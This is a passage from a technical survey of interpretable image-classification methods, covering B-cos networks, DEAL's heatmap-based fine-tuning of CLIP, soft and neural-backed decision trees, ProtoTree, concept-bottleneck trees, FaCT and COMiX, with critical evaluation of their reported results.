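The large gain in recall depended on oversampling, which means showing the network pneumonia cases more often during training. Without it, the plain B-cos network had a recall of 55.6%, compared with 56.1% for the ordinary network, and was slightly more accurate. It still ranked patients better. The probability that a random pneumonia case got a higher score than a random healthy one was 87.7%, up from 83.5% with the ordinary network.

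The filters doubled the overlap with the boxes to about 10%, which is still low, but reduced the share of positive contributions inside them. The two measures can disagree because the overlap counts only pixels above half of the map's maximum. A grid of isolated bright dots covers little area, so it has a low overlap even if the dots are in the right place, while a smoother map covers more.

On a second dataset, with 14 findings, both filters reduced accuracy. Mean average precision, which summarises how well the network ranks the images for each finding, was 50.6% for the ordinary ResNet-50, 53.5% for the plain B-cos version, and just under 48% for the B-cos version with either filter. The paper presents the filtered maps as suitable for clinical use, but its main evidence is the comparison with the boxes and a few example images, which can't show whether the maps help a radiologist make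 a diagnosis.

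## What does DEAL train a vision-language model to do, and is it interpretable by design?

DEAL fine-tunes a vision-language model such as CLIP so that its heatmaps for different concepts fall on different parts of an object. Li, Ma and Peng (2024) introduced the method in *DEAL* after finding that CLIP's heatmaps often fail to distinguish concepts. DEAL adds two terms to the training loss, both calculated from heatmaps. It leaves the network's layers unchanged, whereas B-cos networks have readable maps because of how their neurons compute.

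### The same heatmap for different concepts

CLIP can score how well the text "floppy ears" matches a photograph of a foxhound, and a heatmap method can estimate which pixels raised the score. When Li and colleagues did this for several concepts per photograph, the heatmaps often highlighted the same region of the animal, and some highlighted the background. For a photograph of an airliner, the heatmap for "high wingspan" centred on the tail fin.

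The DEAL paper traces the problem to CLIP's training, which rewards matching an image to its whole caption. If long necks in the captions nearly always belong to giraffes, CLIP can match the captions to the right photographs without working out which pixels show the neck. To test for such associations, the researchers added five photographs of long-necked beakers to a collection of 5,000 images and searched it for "a photo of beaker with long neck". Only two of CLIP's top five results were the beakers. In a similar search for striped cars, only one of the top five was right. The model trained with DEAL found all five both times, though two searches are a very small test.

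Earlier methods for matching words to image regions relied on people to draw boxes around whole objects. Drawing boxes around every part, such as a beak or paw, would take far more work, so DEAL takes its training signal from the model's own heatmaps.

### From a class name to a training loss

The language model GPT-3.5 first lists concepts for each class. When given a plain request, it included some concepts that can't be confirmed from a photograph, such as a bald eagle's wingspan in metres. Li and colleagues therefore gave it examples and asked for distinguishing visual features that overlapped as little as possible. The new list for the eagle included "large, hooked beak" and "white head and tail".

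For each training image, DEAL computes one heatmap for the class name and one for each concept. It uses Grad-CAM if the image encoder is a ResNet-50, and a method by Chefer and colleagues if the encoder is a vision transformer. That method multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, sets negative products to zero and averages the results over the attention heads in a layer.

Let $H_k$ be the heatmap for concept $k$, $K$ the number of concepts and $H_{\text{class}}$ the heatmap for the class name. The two new terms are

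$$R_{\text{disen}} = -\sum_{k}\sum_{j\neq k}\text{Dist}(H_k, H_j), \qquad R_{\text{local}} = \text{Dist}\Big(\frac1K\sum_k H_k,\; H_{\text{class}}\Big),$$

where Dist can be the sum of the absolute differences between two heatmaps. Lowering $R_{\text{disen}}$ pushes the concept heatmaps apart, and lowering $R_{\text{local}}$ pulls their average towards the class heatmap. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}} + \lambda R_{\text{disen}} + \gamma R_{\text{local}}.$$

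The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}}$ is the kind of loss CLIP was originally trained with, applied to sentences that name the class and all its concepts. For the vision transformer, $\lambda$ was 0.05 and $\gamma$ was 0.01.

Suppose a goldfinch photograph has three regions (the cap, the breast and a garden feeder) and the class heatmap is $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$. The table shows four possible pairs of concept heatmaps, with invented numbers.

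| "Black cap" | "Yellow breast" | Distance between the two | Distance of their average from the class heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 |

$R_{\text{local}}$ alone would allow two identical heatmaps, as in the top row. $R_{\text{disen}}$ alone would allow a heatmap for "yellow breast" that highlights the feeder. Together, the terms favour heatmaps that highlight different parts of the bird. But the last two rows have the same loss, even though each concept in the bottom row highlights the other's region. The heatmap terms don't specify which part of a bird is its cap, so that information has to come from CLIP's earlier training and from $\mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}}$.

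The same model produces the class heatmap, so it isn't an independent reference either. If the class heatmap highlights the feeder, $R_{\text{local}}$ pulls the concept heatmaps towards the feeder too.

### Each term alone makes the model worse

Li and colleagues tested the terms separately on ImageNet, using ViT-B/32, a vision transformer with patches of 32 by 32 pixels. They measured "disentanglability" as $R_{\text{disen}}$ on test images, rescaled so that 1 is best. To measure "localisability", they started from a blurred image and restored its pixels in the order the heatmap ranks them. Localisability is high if the concept's score recovers early.

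| Model | Disentanglability | Localisability | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 0.361 | 0.633 | 63.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.323 | 0.618 | 68.9 |
| DEAL without $R_{\text{disen}}$ | 0.354 | 0.657 | 60.4 |
| DEAL without $R_{\text{local}}$ | 0.702 | 0.623 | 62.7 |
| DEAL | 0.397 | 0.673 | 70.8 |

Without $R_{\text{disen}}$, the concept heatmaps tend to become similar, because that is an easy way to make their average match the class heatmap. Without $R_{\text{local}}$, they separate but can highlight parts of the image unrelated to their concepts. Both versions were less accurate than CLIP without fine-tuning, even though they were trained on ImageNet. The heatmap terms therefore affect the model's classifications as well as its heatmaps.

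The version without $R_{\text{local}}$ also had by far the highest disentanglability, 0.702, but its accuracy and localisability were worse than the full method's. High disentanglability alone therefore does not show that heatmaps are good.

### Better heatmaps, by three measures

The main experiments covered ImageNet, the CUB bird dataset, and datasets of food, pets and satellite images. On average across the five, DEAL raised the transformer's disentanglability from 0.400 to 0.435, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 0.390. This is the least convincing of the results, because DEAL trains the model to improve this same measure. The improvement held on images the model had not seen in training, but it only confirms that the heatmaps overlap less.

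Reducing overlap between heatmaps can make them less accurate. One foxhound in the paper has the concepts "tan fur coat" and "floppy ears". If the ears are tan, a correct heatmap for the coat should include them, but $R_{\text{disen}}$ penalises the overlap. "Body" and "brown fur" would have the same problem. Asking GPT-3.5 for features with little overlap makes such pairs rarer but doesn't rule them out. DEAL also uses the same list of concepts for every photograph in a class. If a goldfinch faces away from the camera, DEAL still computes a heatmap for its hidden yellow breast and tries to place it somewhere in the picture.

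Localisability rose from 0.593 to 0.661, compared with 0.612 for ordinary fine-tuning. This is better evidence because the test runs the model on altered images and checks whether the highlighted pixels restore the concept's score. But it measures how faithful the heatmap is to that score, not whether the heatmap is in the right place. If the model's score for "tail" depends on the whole bird, a heatmap of the whole bird can do well.

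Li and colleagues checked the heatmaps' locations against outlines of body parts drawn on 299 bird photographs. They divided the area that the heatmap and outline share by the total area the two cover together. The average was 10.5% for CLIP, 10.2% after ordinary fine-tuning and 15.7% for DEAL. On 24,000 images from another dataset, the average rose from 8.8% to 12.7%. DEAL doesn't train on these outlines, so the improvement is the strongest evidence that concepts moved towards the parts they name. But 15.7% is still a poor match, and the paper overstates the result by calling it accurate localisation. The match is poor partly because the transformer divides the photograph into only 49 patches, and a beak may be smaller than one of them.

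One pass through ImageNet with five concepts per class took 8 hours and 6 minutes, compared with 4 hours and 6 minutes for ordinary fine-tuning. Training time depends on the number of concepts, since each needs its own heatmap. The trained model doesn't need the heatmaps to make predictions.

### How much accuracy comes from DEAL

DEAL averaged 78.8% accuracy on the five datasets, and CLIP averaged 65.7%. Any kind of fine-tuning would produce most of this difference, because CLIP had not been trained on the datasets' labels. CLIP's average is also slightly too low because it includes 41.1% for the satellite images, a figure that the paper's supplement lists for the ResNet-50 version. With the 49.4% listed for the transformer, CLIP's average is 67.3%.

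Ordinary fine-tuning, the fair baseline, averaged 77.7%, so DEAL's two extra terms added 1.1 points on average, and 1.9 points on ImageNet. With ResNet-50 the average gain was 2.1 points, most of it from the satellite images. Li and colleagues attribute the gains to the model relying less on spurious correlations such as watermarks. This is plausible, but they did not test it by removing the watermarks.

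Even the gain of 1.9 points depends on how well the ordinary model was trained. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), from the same laboratory, fine-tuned the same version of CLIP for *Beyond Accuracy: On the Effects of Fine-tuning*. Without DEAL's terms, they reached 70.8% on ImageNet with a method that imitates CLIP's original training and 76.6% with standard fine-tuning. DEAL's 70.8% is therefore not especially high for a fine-tuned CLIP of this size, but the setups differ, so the comparison doesn't show that DEAL lowers accuracy. It is safer to conclude that DEAL improved the heatmaps without lowering accuracy in its own experiments.

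### Is DEAL an ante-hoc method?

The best argument for classifying DEAL as ante-hoc, as Prasse and colleagues do, is the way it scores a class. Instead of comparing the image with the class name, it averages the similarities between the image $I$ and the class's concepts $C_k$:

$$s(I, \text{class}) = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{similarity}(I, C_k).$$

If a photograph has similarities of 0.31 to "black cap", 0.29 to "yellow breast" and 0.24 to "cone-shaped bill", its score for goldfinch is their average, 0.28. The concepts' shares add up exactly to the score, so the explanation satisfies completeness. Another argument for calling DEAL interpretable by design is that explanations shape the model during training, whereas a post-hoc method is applied to a finished network.

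Li and colleagues took this way of scoring from earlier work, and it can be used with unmodified CLIP. It also constrains the model very little. CLIP's similarity is a dot product of scaled embeddings, so averaging the similarities gives the same result as comparing the image with the average of the concepts' text embeddings. Any such average can be split into one share per concept, with the shares adding up to the score. This doesn't guarantee that the share labelled "black cap" measures black caps, and a concept bottleneck model doesn't guarantee it either. DEAL's training may even encourage leakage, because its sentences always name a class together with all its concepts, so the embedding of "black cap" could take on information about goldfinches in general.

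The heatmaps, which are DEAL's contribution, play no part in the prediction. After training, someone could delete the code that draws them without changing any prediction. The DEAL paper describes the function that produces them as a post-hoc explanation method. A self-explaining neural network also trains with a penalty on its explanations, but it predicts by multiplying its concepts by the coefficients that the penalty acts on. A B-cos map comes from the matrix that the network applied to the image.

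The results also depend heavily on the heatmap method. Wang and colleagues counted how many of CLIP's correct ImageNet predictions came with a heatmap that lay mostly on the object. The share was 89% with Chefer's method and 75% with a method that uses only the gradients of the attention weights, although the model and its predictions were identical. DEAL's published tests use the same heatmap methods as its training, so they can't show whether the improvement would appear with another method.

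A concept bottleneck model computes class scores only from concept scores, so users can change a class score by correcting the concept scores. DEAL's averaged score is also computed from concept similarities, but the architecture doesn't require this. The same model can classify an image directly from the class names, as CLIP usually does. If the heatmap for "black cap" highlights the feeder, a user who moves it to the bird's head would not change any score.

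*ECOR* (2024), which also adapts CLIP to explain its predictions, holds that a model must first identify the reasons in an image and then predict the class from them. It writes this as

$$P(c, r \mid I) = P(r \mid I)\,P(c \mid r, I),$$

where $c$ is the class and $r$ the set of reasons. *ECOR* rejects the opposite order, $P(c \mid I)\,P(r \mid c, I)$, as misguided. By the rules of probability, however, both products equal the same joint probability, so the order matters only if the model actually computes in that order. The factor $P(c \mid r, I)$ also lets the class depend on anything else in the image. A bottleneck model is stricter because it uses $P(c \mid r)$. DEAL's averaged score follows *ECOR*'s order, but the heatmaps don't appear anywhere in it.

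DEAL is therefore better described as training a model on explanations than as building them into the model. Its interpretability is weak in Di Marino and colleagues' terms, because the heatmaps affect predictions only through the training loss. The heatmaps need the same faithfulness checks as those from any post-hoc method.

### Training on explanations with outside masks

Some methods before DEAL also trained a network on its own explanations. Right for the Right Reasons, for example, penalises a model for large gradients at pixels outside the region people marked as relevant. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) applies this approach to concepts. A language model proposes concepts for each class, and a segmentation model marks them in the training images. Fine-tuning then raises the values in the network's relevance map inside the marked areas and lowers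 them outside.

Another model marks the areas, so this method has the independent reference that DEAL lacks. The marked areas can also include useful surroundings, such as a branch in a picture of a parrot. But the method merges all of an image's concepts into one mask, so it can't teach the network which region is the beak and which is the wing. With only 1,500 training images, it made several vision transformers more accurate on five collections of unusual images, such as sketches and objects seen from odd angles.

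Elisha and colleagues also report that without a term that keeps the predictions close to the original ones, the relevance maps come to resemble the objects' true outlines, but accuracy falls severely. A network can thus learn to produce convincing maps while getting worse at its task. After any training on explanations, the appearance of the maps is therefore weak evidence, and tests that the training did not optimise for provide stronger evidence.

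### Correct predictions with correct reasons

DEAL belongs to a line of work on predictions that are "doubly right", a term Mao and colleagues introduced in 2023 for a correct label with a correct reason. Li, Ma and Peng (2024) continued this work in *Beyond Accuracy: Ensuring Correct Predictions With Correct Rationales*. They acknowledge that heatmaps based on attention and gradients may be unfaithful, and replace them with maps that compare the model's output for each image patch with the text. Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to tumours in *Why Is There a Tumor?*, where the model must give clinical concepts as reasons and locate them in the scan.

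Wang and colleagues developed two measures for such models. They call a heatmap valid if at least half of its total intensity lies on the object. "Prediction trustworthiness" is the share of correct predictions that have a valid heatmap. "Inference reliability" is the share of predictions with a valid heatmap that are correct. They found that ordinary fine-tuning usually lowers trustworthiness and raises reliability. For the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP on ImageNet, trustworthiness fell from 89% to 86% and reliability rose from 61% to 79%.

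These figures imply that the share of all images with a valid heatmap hardly changed, from about 85% to 83%. Reliability rose mainly because accuracy did, from 58% to 77%. There were exceptions to the pattern, such as the CUB birds, where standard fine-tuning raised the same model's trustworthiness from 31% to 55%. Wang and colleagues computed each heatmap for the correct class, even when the model had predicted another one. A valid heatmap beside a wrong prediction therefore shows that the model could find the object, but not that it based its answer on that object. They did not study the heatmaps' faithfulness.

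A model can give a valid written reason for a wrong answer. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) examines models that take images and text and give reasons for their judgements. Training on reasoning raised the share of cases with both a valid reason and a correct prediction from 33% to 59%, averaged over four models. But between 74% and 81% of the remaining wrong predictions came with reasons that fitted both the image and the model's decision, so a user who trusted every sensible reason would accept most of these mistakes.

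Making a model smaller can separate the two kinds of correctness further. In *Toward Low-Latency Vision-Language Models with Doubly-Correct Predictions in Egocentric Visual Understanding*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) removed 20% of the weights from the image encoder of a video model that recognises kitchen tasks. With the best existing method, the model's accuracy in naming the handled object fell from 28% to 17%. Among its correct predictions, the share with a heatmap on the right object rose from 27% to 32%. But when the heatmap was on the right object, the model named the object correctly 25% of the time, down from 36%.

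Their own method uses the model's heatmaps to decide which weights to keep, and it held object accuracy at 27.5%. It saved less computation, though, needing 6.6 billion operations compared with 5.8 billion for the older method and 7.5 billion for the full encoder. Using the heatmaps alone left object accuracy unchanged at 24.1%. Accuracy improved only when the researchers gave more influence to heatmaps of objects whose names more closely matched the predicted action.

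## Can trees, concepts and B-cos layers be combined in one model?

People can follow a decision tree's logic, but the tree needs meaningful inputs. A concept bottleneck model could supply them, although it computes its concept scores with an ordinary deep network. B-cos layers would expose that computation, but they don't attach names to the features they compute. Researchers have put trees on top of neural networks and concept scores, and have built concept models from B-cos layers, but none of the models described below combines all three.

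### Soft trees

A single pixel makes a poor question, so Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, let every question use the whole image. Each inner node $i$ has one weight per pixel and a constant. It computes the probability of taking the right-hand branch,

$$p_i(x) = \sigma(w_i\cdot x + b_i),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. This probability changes smoothly with the weights, so gradient-based training can adjust all the nodes at once, which is impossible with yes-or-no tests. Each leaf has a fixed probability for every class.

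The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the branch probabilities along the path to it, and the model predicts from the most probable leaf. In a tree of depth eight, the explanation is therefore eight weight patterns and the branch taken at each. Averaging over all the leaves was slightly more accurate, but it makes every prediction depend on all 255 patterns in the tree.

On MNIST, a tree of depth eight reached 94.45% accuracy, and a small convolutional network reached 99.21%. Frosst and Hinton then trained the tree on a mixture of the true labels and the network's predictions, a technique called distillation, which raised the tree's accuracy to 96.76%. Rudin's objection to models that imitate a black box doesn't apply here, because the tree replaces the network and its explanations describe its own predictions.

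Every part of a soft tree can be inspected, but its weight patterns are readable only for simple images. One node near the bottom separates threes from eights by testing for ink in the two gaps that an eight closes and a three leaves open. This works because the digits are centred. A goldfinch can appear anywhere in a photograph, so a fixed pattern of pixel weights would fail for much the same reason as a test on a single pixel.

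### A tree made from a network's last layer

In *NBDT*, Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020) keep a trained image network and turn only its last linear layer into a tree, which they call a neural-backed decision tree. Each class's weight vector in that layer becomes a leaf. A clustering algorithm pairs the most similar classes, then merges the groups until only the root is left. Each inner node's vector is the average of the leaf vectors below it. To choose a branch, the model takes the dot product of each child's vector with the network's features for the image and applies softmax.

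Averaging the vectors also averages the dot products, so an inner node's score is the average score of the classes below it. If the network gives "dog" 6 points, "cat" 4, "plane" 2 and "ship" 0, the animal branch scores 5 and the vehicle branch 1, and softmax gives the animal branch a probability of 98%. The tree regroups the network's class scores but doesn't show what in the picture produced them, and all the layers before the last one remain a black box.

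The tree's accuracy was close to the original network's on CIFAR-10 (97.55% compared with 97.62%) and ImageNet (76.6% compared with 77.2%), and slightly higher on CIFAR-100 (82.97% compared with 82.09%). Most of the gain on CIFAR-100 came from an additional training loss on the tree's path probabilities, since training with this loss also raised the ordinary last layer's accuracy to 82.87%.

The nodes get their names afterwards from WordNet, a hierarchy of English nouns. The parent of "dog" and "cat" becomes "mammal", the narrowest category that includes both. The name describes the classes below the node, not the evidence the node uses. Birds and planes can end up under the same node because both appear against the sky, and WordNet has no category for that.

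To test the node names, Wan and colleagues gave the "animal or vehicle" node pictures of classes that were absent from training. The node put 74.8% of them on the correct side, while the ordinary network's predicted class was on the correct side for 66.1%. The node had therefore learned something broader than its training classes, but its name was still misleading for about a quarter of the pictures.

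In a survey, people saw the explanations for three images and had to find the one that the model had misclassified. They succeeded in 237 of 600 cases with the tree's decisions and in 87 with heatmaps. Guessing would succeed in about 200, so the tree's explanations helped only a little and the heatmaps seem to have misled people, although Wan and colleagues present the result as a nearly threefold improvement. The survey did leave out the tree's final decision, where about 37% of its errors occur.

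### Questions about parts of the image

ProtoTree, which Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, introduced, asks at each node whether the image contains a part that resembles a learned example, called a prototype. A convolutional network first turns the image into a grid of vectors. The node finds the vector $\tilde z^*$ closest to its prototype $p_n$ and sends the image to the right with probability

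$$\exp(-\lVert \tilde z^* - p_n\rVert).$$

A distance of zero gives a probability of 1, and a large distance gives a probability near zero. Suppose a goldfinch is at a distance of 0.1 from a prototype of a black cap and 0.2 from one of a yellow breast. The two probabilities are 0.90 and 0.82, so the goldfinch reaches the leaf that requires both features with a probability of 0.74. During training, all leaves contribute to the prediction in proportion to these probabilities. After training, the tree can switch to yes-or-no decisions, which Nauta and colleagues report does not reduce accuracy.

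Training needs only class labels. At the end of training, the method replaces every prototype with the closest vector from a training image, so a user can see the matching part of a real photograph. In one example, the tree identifies a scarlet tanager by its red chest, its black wing and the absence of a black stripe near the eye.

ProtoTree builds on ProtoPNet, a 2019 network that adds up weighted similarities to ten prototypes per class. For the 200 bird species in CUB, ProtoPNet compares each photograph with 2,000 prototypes. A pruned ProtoTree has about 200 prototypes and uses eight per photograph on average. Nauta and colleagues report that a single tree was more accurate than ProtoPNet, but they needed an ensemble of five trees to compete with opaque networks, which gives a reader five paths to follow instead of one.

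The convolutional network and its measure of similarity remain black boxes. A user who sees two red patches side by side can't tell whether the network matched their colour, their texture or something else. Each vector in the grid can also depend on a much larger part of the photograph than the piece shown. The person looking at the pictures supplies the words "red chest". *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) points out that prototypes learned without concept labels may capture patterns that recur in the images but don't match any human concept.

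### A tree over concept scores

A designer can replace the linear last layer of a concept bottleneck model with a decision tree that tests the model's named concepts. The explanation for a bird's predicted species is then a path through the tree, such as "black cap, yellow breast". Correcting a concept on that path can change the predicted species in one step, but correcting any other concept has no effect, whereas in a linear layer a correction to any concept with a non-zero weight shifts the class scores.

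In *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Ragkousis and Parbhoo use such trees to find leakage, which is class information in a concept score that doesn't belong to the concept. They first train a tree on the true yes-or-no concept labels. Because this tree isn't trained on probabilities, it can't use leaked information. They then take the training images in each leaf and replace the yes-or-no values of the concepts on the path to that leaf with the concept predictor's probabilities. If a new tree can split the leaf further, the extra information must have come from those probabilities. The new tree has to keep the same minimum number of images per leaf, so that a lower minimum can't be the reason for the split.

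In the earlier example of the goldfinch and the chickadee, the first tree puts both birds in the leaf "black cap". The second tree splits that leaf at a score of 0.75, and the method reports the one bit of leakage at that split.

In one real case, the first tree couldn't tell the red-bellied from the red-headed woodpecker with the available concepts. The second tree separated them by whether the probability of a solid breast pattern was below 70%. A user can accept this rule or fall back on the first tree's leaf, which predicts the more common of the two species.

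The method also confirms that joint training leaks more than training the concept predictor separately. On handwritten digits described by concepts such as length and thickness, one leaf's accuracy rose from 45% to 58% with separately trained scores, which leaked 0.23 bits, and to 81% with jointly trained scores, which leaked 0.97 bits.

The next table shows accuracy in percent. For the bird task, the researchers deliberately kept only 45 of the 112 concepts. The hospital task is to predict which intensive-care patients will recover, using 18 concepts about organ failure. Entropy-Net is a neural network that produces logical formulas as explanations.

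| Last step of the model | Birds | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, yes-or-no concepts | 46.5 | 81.7 |
| Same tree with leaking splits added | 47.4 | 82.1 |
| Tree, probabilities throughout | 55.6 | 83.1 |
| Entropy-Net, yes-or-no concepts | 56.1 | 82.7 |
| Entropy-Net, probabilities | 65.2 | 83.3 |
| Opaque network without concepts | 84.4 | 92.7 |

On the birds, the tree was almost ten points less accurate than Entropy-Net when both used the same yes-or-no concepts. But when Entropy-Net used probabilities, its formulas matched its own predictions for only 47% of the birds, so a user who applied the formulas would have been right 42% of the time. A tree's path always gives the tree's own prediction, so the tree with probabilities was the better model for someone relying on the written rule, although its rules may include leaked information.

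Ragkousis and Parbhoo acknowledge that the full tree is hard to inspect for large datasets. Their method can show which concept leaks and for which group of birds, but it can't show which pixels carry the extra information, because the concept predictor is still an ordinary deep network.

### New arrangements of trees and concepts

In *Concept Flow Models* (2026), every node of a tree is a small concept bottleneck with its own short list of concepts. The node uses its concept scores to give each branch a probability, and a class's probability is the product of the branch probabilities along its path. A user would read a few relevant concepts at each step instead of one long list. Having concepts at each node is also an advantage over a neural-backed tree, where a node has only a category name. The method uses CLIP as its image encoder and leaves it unchanged, so the encoder is still opaque.

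*Tree of Concepts* (2026) reverses the order for clinical records. It trains a decision tree, freezes it and treats its leaves as the concepts. A neural network called LeafNet then learns to predict which leaf a patient belongs to, and a second part predicts the outcome from LeafNet's probabilities. If the link between symptoms and outcomes changes over time, a hospital can update the second part without changing what the leaves mean. However, the explanation is weaker because LeafNet estimates the leaf instead of applying the tree's tests, so it can assign a patient to a leaf whose conditions the patient doesn't meet.

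In *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026) replace the single last step of a concept bottleneck model with several simple expressions. Each can be linear or a formula built from operators the user allows. Like the branches of a tree, the expressions let a concept count differently in different cases, and each is still short enough to read.

### FaCT: exact sums through named concepts

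*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) combines B-cos layers with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a layer's values as a few active units. It inserts the autoencoder between two layers of a trained B-cos network, leaving the network's weights unchanged, and treats each of the autoencoder's units as a concept. The rest of the network receives only the autoencoder's reconstruction of the layer's values, so all the information behind the class score has to pass through the concepts.

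FaCT's sparse autoencoder has no added constants, unlike an ordinary one. Its ReLU multiplies each value by 1 or 0, so for a given image the autoencoder is linear, like the B-cos layers around it. Multiplying the matrices after the autoencoder therefore splits a logit exactly into concept contributions, and multiplying those before it splits a concept's activation exactly into pixel contributions. With autoencoders at two depths, the method can also measure how much an earlier concept contributes to a later one. In a picture of a school bus, a "yellow" concept from an early layer contributed 4.3% of the logit, and a "curve" concept contributed 2.9% of the activation of a later "wheel" concept.

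These sums are exact for FaCT but not for the original B-cos network, because the autoencoder's reconstruction loses some information. This reduced accuracy by less than 3% on ImageNet compared with the original B-cos networks, and by less than 1% on the CUB birds when the autoencoder was in one of the last two blocks. The autoencoder added little computing time. DenseNet-121 took 108 to 112 seconds to process 50,000 images with it, compared with 104 seconds without it.

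### Measuring whether a concept is consistent

FaCT has 8,192 or 16,384 concepts per layer, and many have no counterpart in existing annotations, such as the mast of a ship. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore measure consistency with DINOv2, another image network, which gives similar feature vectors to similar parts of different pictures. For concept $k$ in image $I$, they average DINOv2's vectors over the pixels, weighted by the concept's map, and call the result $e_{k,I}$. The consistency of the concept is

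$$\sum_{I\neq J} S_{k,I}\,S_{k,J}\cos(e_{k,I},\,e_{k,J}),$$

where $S_{k,I}$ is the share of the concept's total activation that falls on image $I$. The final score, which they call the C²-score, is the average over all concepts minus the value for random maps. In the last block of ResNet-50, FaCT scored 0.37, and the B-cos network's own channels scored 0.09.

This measure assumes that images DINOv2 represents as similar also look similar to people. As a check, 38 volunteers rated groups of ten images from 1 to 5 by how well they could recognise a single concept in each group. Every volunteer's ratings of the late concepts correlated positively with the C²-score, and for 20 volunteers the correlation was above 0.7. The volunteers also found FaCT's concepts far easier to interpret than the B-cos channels, although some concepts still got low ratings.

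Half of the FaCT groups came with pixel maps. The maps raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about half a point on average. The paper's plot of this comparison includes only concepts that scored 2.5 or less without the maps. Part of the rise in that plot may be chance, since ratings that are unusually low in one group of people tend to be higher in the next.

The researchers tested how well FaCT's contributions measure the concepts' importance by deleting concepts in order of contribution. The logit and accuracy fell faster than when they ordered the concepts by other measures. In early layers, accuracy collapsed after a few deletions because a handful of concepts were active in every image. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues suspect that these concepts represent an average of the features, which the autoencoder needs for every reconstruction. The autoencoder has no constants and seems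 to have learned a substitute for one, much as some B-cos networks did with the edge of the image. FaCT's contributions still outperformed the other measures when the researchers excluded these concepts from the test.

The concepts also depend partly on how the autoencoder was trained. Autoencoders with different sparsity settings scored 0.70 to 0.76 on a measure of how well their concepts agree, so retraining could produce somewhat different concepts for explaining the same picture.

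### COMiX: votes from training images

Sivaprasad, Kangin and colleagues (2025), in *COMiX*, explain a B-cos network's features with examples. For each class, COMiX selects the few features that carry the most information about whether an image belongs to it. Given a new photograph, it proceeds as follows:

1. It finds the training image with the most similar features overall and uses that image's class as a provisional label.
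2. It takes the features selected for the provisional class.
3. For each of these features, it finds the training images with the closest value, and each votes for its own class.
4. The class with the most votes is the prediction.

The explanation shows a feature's B-cos map on the new photograph beside its map on the matching training image. The table compares accuracy in percent.

| Data and network | Ordinary | ProtoPNet | B-cos | COMiX |
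|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ResNet-34 | 76.0 | 72.4 | 74.3 | 73.8 |
| Birds, DenseNet-161 | 80.0 | 75.4 | 76.1 | 76.1 |
| Birds, vision transformer | 79.6 | – | 79.2 | 74.1 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 78.9 | – | 77.8 | 74.3 |

COMiX hardly reduced accuracy at all on the convolutional B-cos networks, but reduced it by 3.5 to 5 points on the transformers. It can also use a different collection of reference images without retraining, so a hospital could, for example, replace the training images with scans it trusts.

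The votes are part of the computation, but the paired maps don't show how the model chooses the provisional label, which depends on all the features and determines which of them can vote. Sivaprasad and colleagues list this as a limitation. Their proof that the explanation is sufficient for the prediction also assumes that every vote agrees with the provisional label, but in practice votes can differ. For one photograph of a Bombay cat, the matches were seven Bombay cats and a boxer dog. Each match is based on the value of a single feature, which two quite different animals can share.

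The tests of the maps gave mixed results. When the researchers added pixels in order of importance, COMiX scored 0.74, while the best of six post-hoc heatmap methods scored 0.49. When they deleted the important pixels, COMiX did worse than all six. The figures for the other methods come from another paper, so differences between the networks may have affected both comparisons. Sivaprasad and colleagues evaluated the features only by measuring how concentrated the features' values are. On the birds, COMiX scored 0.52 and an ordinary transformer 0.42. A concentrated feature shortens an explanation, but it may not mean anything to a person.

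### Giving named concepts something to check

FaCT and COMiX leave the naming of concepts to people. Other recent designs start with named concepts and add evidence that a user can inspect. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* ties concepts to visual prototypes, because a bottleneck model's interpretability depends on whether its concepts mean what their names suggest. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) describes how a model can use prototypes to detect a concept. For example, an object closer to "book" and "fridge" than to "apple" and "ball" should get a low score for "round". A user can check whether the examples fit the concept's name, but the network still determines which objects count as close.

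*What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) describes a model that maps where the evidence for each concept lies in an image, pools each map into one number, rescales the number and passes it to a linear classifier. During training, outlines of the relevant regions guide the maps. DEAL also trains its heatmaps, but deleting them would not change its predictions, whereas this model needs its maps to compute a class score. However, the model builds its maps from a network's internal grid of features, so unlike B-cos maps, they don't explain how the network computed that grid from the pixels.

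### One prediction, step by step

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues trace a basketball photograph that FaCT labelled "volleyball". The original B-cos maps for the two classes didn't make clear why the network had confused them. In FaCT's explanation, four concepts contributed to both logits, one contributed only to "volleyball" and one only to "basketball". The table follows concept A, the first of the shared concepts, through the model. "Exact" means a user can check the arithmetic, and "learned" means training determined the result, which may not make sense to people.

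| Step | Kind of link |
|---|---|
| Pixel contributions add up to the activation of concept A | Exact |
| Concept A responds to this pattern and not to another | Learned |
| The contributions of A and the other concepts add up to the "volleyball" logit | Exact |
| A certain amount of A counts towards "volleyball" | Learned |
| "Volleyball" has the highest logit, so it is the prediction | Exact |
| Concept A means "ball" | Interpreted by a person |
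| The ball helped to confuse the two sports | Interpreted by a person |

The names are the least certain part. The researchers described the four shared concepts as a ball, jerseys, a person in a sports shirt, and limbs. An automatic labelling method based on CLIP gave "balls", "jerseys", "rugby" and "flexible", even after the researchers had picked the best of three suggestions for each. A reader who saw only the word "rugby" would understand the mistake differently, although the contributions would be the same. Checking the last step would require running the network again on the photograph without the ball.

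### What would happen with a tree on top

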